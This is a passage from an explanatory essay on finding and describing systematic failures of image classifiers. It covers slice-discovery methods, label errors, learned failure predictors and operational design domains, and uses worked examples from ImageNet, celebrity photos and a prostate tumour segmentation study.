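Singla and colleagues also searched each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for a group of images that held more than 20% of the class's errors and had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above that of the class. They found such a group in 60% of the classes using one coordinate, and in 90% using up to three. They used training images, which are more plentiful (about 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set), but a classifier's errors on these may not match its errors on new photos. A group can also meet both criteria while almost 80% of the class's errors lie outside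 it.

### Coverage of a natural failure

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports enough figures to calculate how much of a natural failure one phrase covers. The researchers tested whether a widely used image classifier would recognise a person in each of 202,599 celebrity photos. It was right on 94.44% of them, leaving about 11,300 errors. It often labelled the photo "artifact" when the person wore a hat, probably because it treated the hat as the main object.

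The classifier failed on 44% of the people annotated in the dataset as wearing a hat but not as bald. This group probably includes almost everyone in a hat. The table compares it with narrower and broader groups, and with the top slices that Domino and Spotlight returned for the same classifier.

| Group | Share of data | Error rate | Lift | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in hats | 4.8% | 44% | 7.9 | 38% |
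| Women in hats | 1.5% | 69% | 12.4 | 18% |
| Domino's top slice | 5.8% | 62% | 11.1 | 64% |
| Spotlight's top slice | 2.0% | 92% | 16.5 | 33% |

The three-word description "wearing a hat" covers well over a third of the errors but leaves nearly 7,000 uncovered. Adding "woman" raises the lift and halves the coverage.

Domino's slice covers far more errors than the photos of people in hats do, but it is hard to name. The overlaps that Gannamaneni and colleagues report imply that only about 36% of its photos show people in hats. They found Domino's descriptions generic, and they doubt that the photos in a slice with 64% of all the errors can share one concept. About 81% of the photos in Spotlight's slice show people in hats, but Spotlight doesn't write descriptions, and the researchers found it hard to tell from sample photos what set the slice apart. The error rates of both slices are probably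 inflated, because both methods use the model's errors to choose photos.

Other clustering methods leave out many errors before the description step. InfEmbed's 25 ImageNet slices held about 40% of the classifier's errors, and ProbeLLM left between 32% and 51% of the failures unclustered. FailureScope put every failure in a group, but the groups were barely distinct from one another. A cluster's errors count as explained only if its description is true. If half of the descriptions were wrong, as in the study by Johnson and colleagues, and the clusters held 40% of the errors, true descriptions would cover about 20%. That study also found that readers often describe the same slice differently, so coverage would depend on who wrote the description.

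### Errors that are not the model's fault

Some of the unexplained failures come from the labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), people reviewed the apparent mistakes of strong classifiers. They judged a significant fraction of the predictions correct and could not decide about others.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined a later and stronger model, which made 676 apparent mistakes even when photos could have several correct labels. Earlier reviewers had never seen 221 of these predictions, because no previous model had made them. A panel of five reviewed the 221 and judged that in 140 cases the model was right or the label was wrong. This reduced the number of apparent mistakes by 21%, to 536.

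If 20 of the 100 errors in the snow example were of this kind and none involved snow, the snow description would cover 30 of the 80 real errors, or 37.5%, leaving 50 unexplained instead of 70.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) instead sorts errors into six types. Two come from faults in the labels, where two classes overlap in meaning or a photo lacks a label that applies to it. Two are confusions between closely related things, and one of these covers objects that have no ImageNet class of their own. The last two are errors on unusual examples of a class and errors caused by spurious correlations. Errors that fit none of the six types count as severe "model failures".

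A scheme like this can name a large share of the errors without predicting any. "Confused two similar dog breeds" describes a mistake after it has happened. Every member of the group is an error by definition, so a developer can't collect new photos that match the description and measure the model's accuracy on them. "Dogs photographed from behind" may explain fewer errors, but a developer can collect such photos and test the model on them.

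### Descriptions against learned failure predictors

Coverage doesn't show whether the remaining errors have a pattern that nobody has described or no pattern at all. One way to find out is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors from its embeddings or its confidence. AUC puts this predictor and a verbal rule on the same scale. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of the share of errors it flags and the share of correct answers it doesn't flag. The rule "the photo shows snow" flags 30% of the errors and doesn't flag 96.3% of the correct answers, so its AUC is 0.63.

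Suppose a trained predictor reached 0.80 on new photos. The difference would show that the errors follow some pattern beyond snow. That pattern might still be describable, since part of it might be another slice that nobody has thought of yet, such as cars at night. If the predictor also scored 0.63, the developer would have no evidence of a further pattern, although a better predictor might still find one.

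Singla and colleagues state that their rules are meant to guide engineers, not to predict failure. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) instead proposes explaining a model by predicting when its output is wrong, which makes such a comparison possible.

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, come close to making this comparison. They studied models that outline tumours on scans, and counted an outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with the experts' outline. They trained sparse autoencoders, with 1,536 features each, on six layers of the model, and trained a classifier to predict failures from the features' activations. On average, failures activated fewer features than successes did, and activated them more weakly.

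The predictor was trained on prostate scans from three Dutch medical centres and tested on 158 scans from another collection, where its AUC was 0.736. Four measures based on the tumour model's confidence had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. So the tumour model's internal state contained information about its failures that the confidence measures did not capture.

It is less clear how much of that information people could put into words. Ma and colleagues named a feature if the area where it was active overlapped by at least half with a structure that experts had marked, such as a tumour or a zone of the prostate. Two radiologists agreed with every name they were shown. In the published ranking, the five features that mattered most for predicting failure all had a readable meaning, such as "partial tumour" or the edge of the gland. But Ma and colleagues also report that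 some of the most predictive features had no readable meaning. They don't report retraining the predictor on the named features alone, which would estimate what the names miss.

Even the full predictor leaves a lot unexplained. Its AUC is 0.736, so it ranks a random success as riskier than a random failure about a quarter of the time. Nourbakhsh and colleagues got a similar AUC when predicting a language model's wrong answers.

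### Why some failures resist description

Singla and colleagues give three reasons for not trying to describe every failure. The available features may be incomplete, few patterns hold for many examples at once, and some failures are very rare in the data.

The second reason applies even when every relevant condition has a name. Suppose a driving model misses a pedestrian whenever at least three of five conditions hold: it is dusk, it is raining, there is glare, the person is far away, or the person is partly hidden. In a set of 2,000 photos, each condition holds for 20% of the photos, independently of the others. The model then fails on about 116 photos, or 5.8%.

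| Description | Photos | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at dusk" | 400 | 18% | 62% |
| "at dusk in the rain" | 80 | 49% | 34% |
| "at dusk in the rain with glare" | 16 | 100% | 14% |

The failure can be described in one sentence, but a search over combinations of attributes can't return that description, because "at least three of five" isn't a single combination. The search would need ten three-condition slices, each with about 16 photos, to cover all the errors. Something like this may be why Konforti and colleagues found that most land birds on water were classified correctly, and why slices with more defining features are harder to find. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) also notes that several dimensions of the data can affect a result at once, which makes a suspected weakness harder to analyse.

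Other failures may depend on features that people don't perceive. Researchers can make *adversarial examples*, photos changed so slightly that they look the same to a person but get a different answer from the classifier. When Singla and colleagues altered photos to exaggerate one coordinate of an ordinary network, the results were noisy and people could not see the changes. Barlow therefore takes its coordinates from a robust network, one trained to resist slight changes like those in adversarial examples. These coordinates are easier to describe, but the tested model may not use them.

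Singla and colleagues also tested this robust network with Barlow. Using one coordinate, they found a useful group in 98% of its classes, compared with 60% for the ordinary network. This fits the idea that imperceptible features make failures harder to describe. But the coordinates came from the robust network, which gave it an advantage, and with up to three coordinates both networks reached 90%.

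Accidents in the training data can also cause failures that look arbitrary. InfEmbed's slice of vine snakes and analogue clocks makes sense only to someone who has seen the clock hands in the training photos. In one of Konforti and colleagues' slices, the keywords described blond men without big noses. Such men made up about 1.5% of the data, compared with about 22% for the corresponding group of women. The keywords fit the photos, but a reader would have to check the training data to learn that rarity was the likely cause.

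Finally, some errors are noise. If annotators mislabel photos at random, the resulting errors have nothing in common, so no description can cover them with a lift much above 1. Konforti and colleagues expect some of CB-SLICE's groups to be noise of this kind. They rank groups by whether their members share the same wrong answer and lie close together, and they mark down very small groups.

### Would a richer vocabulary help?

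The leftover errors may be partly due to the limited vocabulary of current methods. GH-ESD's sentences matched 90% of the slices in the GESD benchmark, while HiBug2's tag combinations matched only 71%, which is good evidence that sentences can describe failures that tags miss.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger language models would do better still. When Zhang and colleagues had three language models write GH-ESD's hypotheses for photos of six kinds of object, precision-at-10 was 0.69 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GESD, HiBug2 scored 0.63 with either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of model for matching photos to hypotheses made a much larger difference, so better image-reading models may help more than better models for writing hypotheses.

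The 90% figure also can't show how much of a model's failure can be put into words, because the benchmark contains only errors from slices that its makers had already described. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete and that a method can miss failures that are too rare in the dataset. A better test of the optimistic view would include all of the model's errors, enlarge the vocabulary, and check on new photos whether coverage rises without a fall in lift.

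### Stated conditions of use

Safety engineers also need descriptions to specify where a system is meant to work. The developer of a driving system writes down its intended conditions, such as certain roads, weather and lighting, which engineers call the *operational design domain*. Medical devices similarly come with a statement of the patients and scans they are intended for. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that standards and research on AI in cars, aircraft and trains increasingly rely on such domains to decide whether test data are complete.

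Their own method starts from a list of this kind, which for pedestrians might include age, clothing colour and how much of the body is hidden. CLIP tags each photo on every dimension in the list, and a modified version of SliceLine searches single tags and pairs of tags for slices whose error rate is at least 1.5 times the average. The descriptions therefore always use terms that the safety engineers chose.

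CLIP's tags contain mistakes, which tend to hide a gap, so Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for them. Suppose a share *p* of the photos tagged "snow" really show snow, and a share *q* of those tagged "no snow" really don't. If the measured error rates on the two sets are *a* and *b*, the estimated error rate in snow is

$$\hat e_{\text{snow}}=\frac{a\,q-b\,(1-p)}{p+q-1}$$

With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.99, *a* = 24.7% and *b* = 3.95%, the formula gives about 30%, which is the true rate in the snow example. When a tag carries almost no information, the denominator approaches zero and the method discards the slice. The researchers estimate *p* and *q* by hand-checking 60 photos per attribute.

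On the celebrity photos, the measured error rate for women in hats was 38%, the corrected rate was 61%, and the true rate was 69%. For people in hats without beards, the correction overshot, raising the rate from 33% to 69% when the true rate was 51%. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it.

The formula assumes that the tested model fails equally often on correctly and wrongly tagged photos, but the researchers found that this doesn't always hold. The assumption seems especially doubtful for street scenes. CLIP tags celebrity portraits well but does worse on pedestrians, who are often distant, badly lit or partly hidden. A pedestrian detector is likely to struggle with the same people. The researchers also filter out pedestrians by their size in pixels to avoid bad tags, which could remove some of the hardest cases from the test.

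A more basic limit, which Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method finds weaknesses only along the listed dimensions. In the example with five conditions, it would flag at least 15 slices, one for each condition and each pair, but the actual rule would not be among them. If glare weren't on the list, the engineers would see only part of the pattern. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* argues that a safety investigation must consider every dimension that could affect performance, and expects those dimensions to be understandable to people. Features like the unreadable ones in the tumour study don't meet that expectation.

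Accuracy can also vary widely within the stated conditions of use. The celebrity photos are all portraits, which should make it easy to recognise a person, but the classifier was 94% accurate overall and about 56% accurate for people in hats. The written conditions for a pneumothorax classifier intended for adults would be the same for patients with and without chest drains. If a developer responded to the snow failure by excluding snow from the conditions of use, her model would be right on 96.3% of the 1,900 permitted photos, but she wouldn't know how the 70 errors were distributed among them.

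A learned failure predictor could help her even if she never manages to describe the failures in words. She could train it on some of the permitted photos and test it on others. If it ranked the failures well above the successes, the model's accuracy would be uneven within the stated conditions. She couldn't write the conditions to exclude the photos where the model does worse, but she could have the system pass the riskiest inputs to a person.
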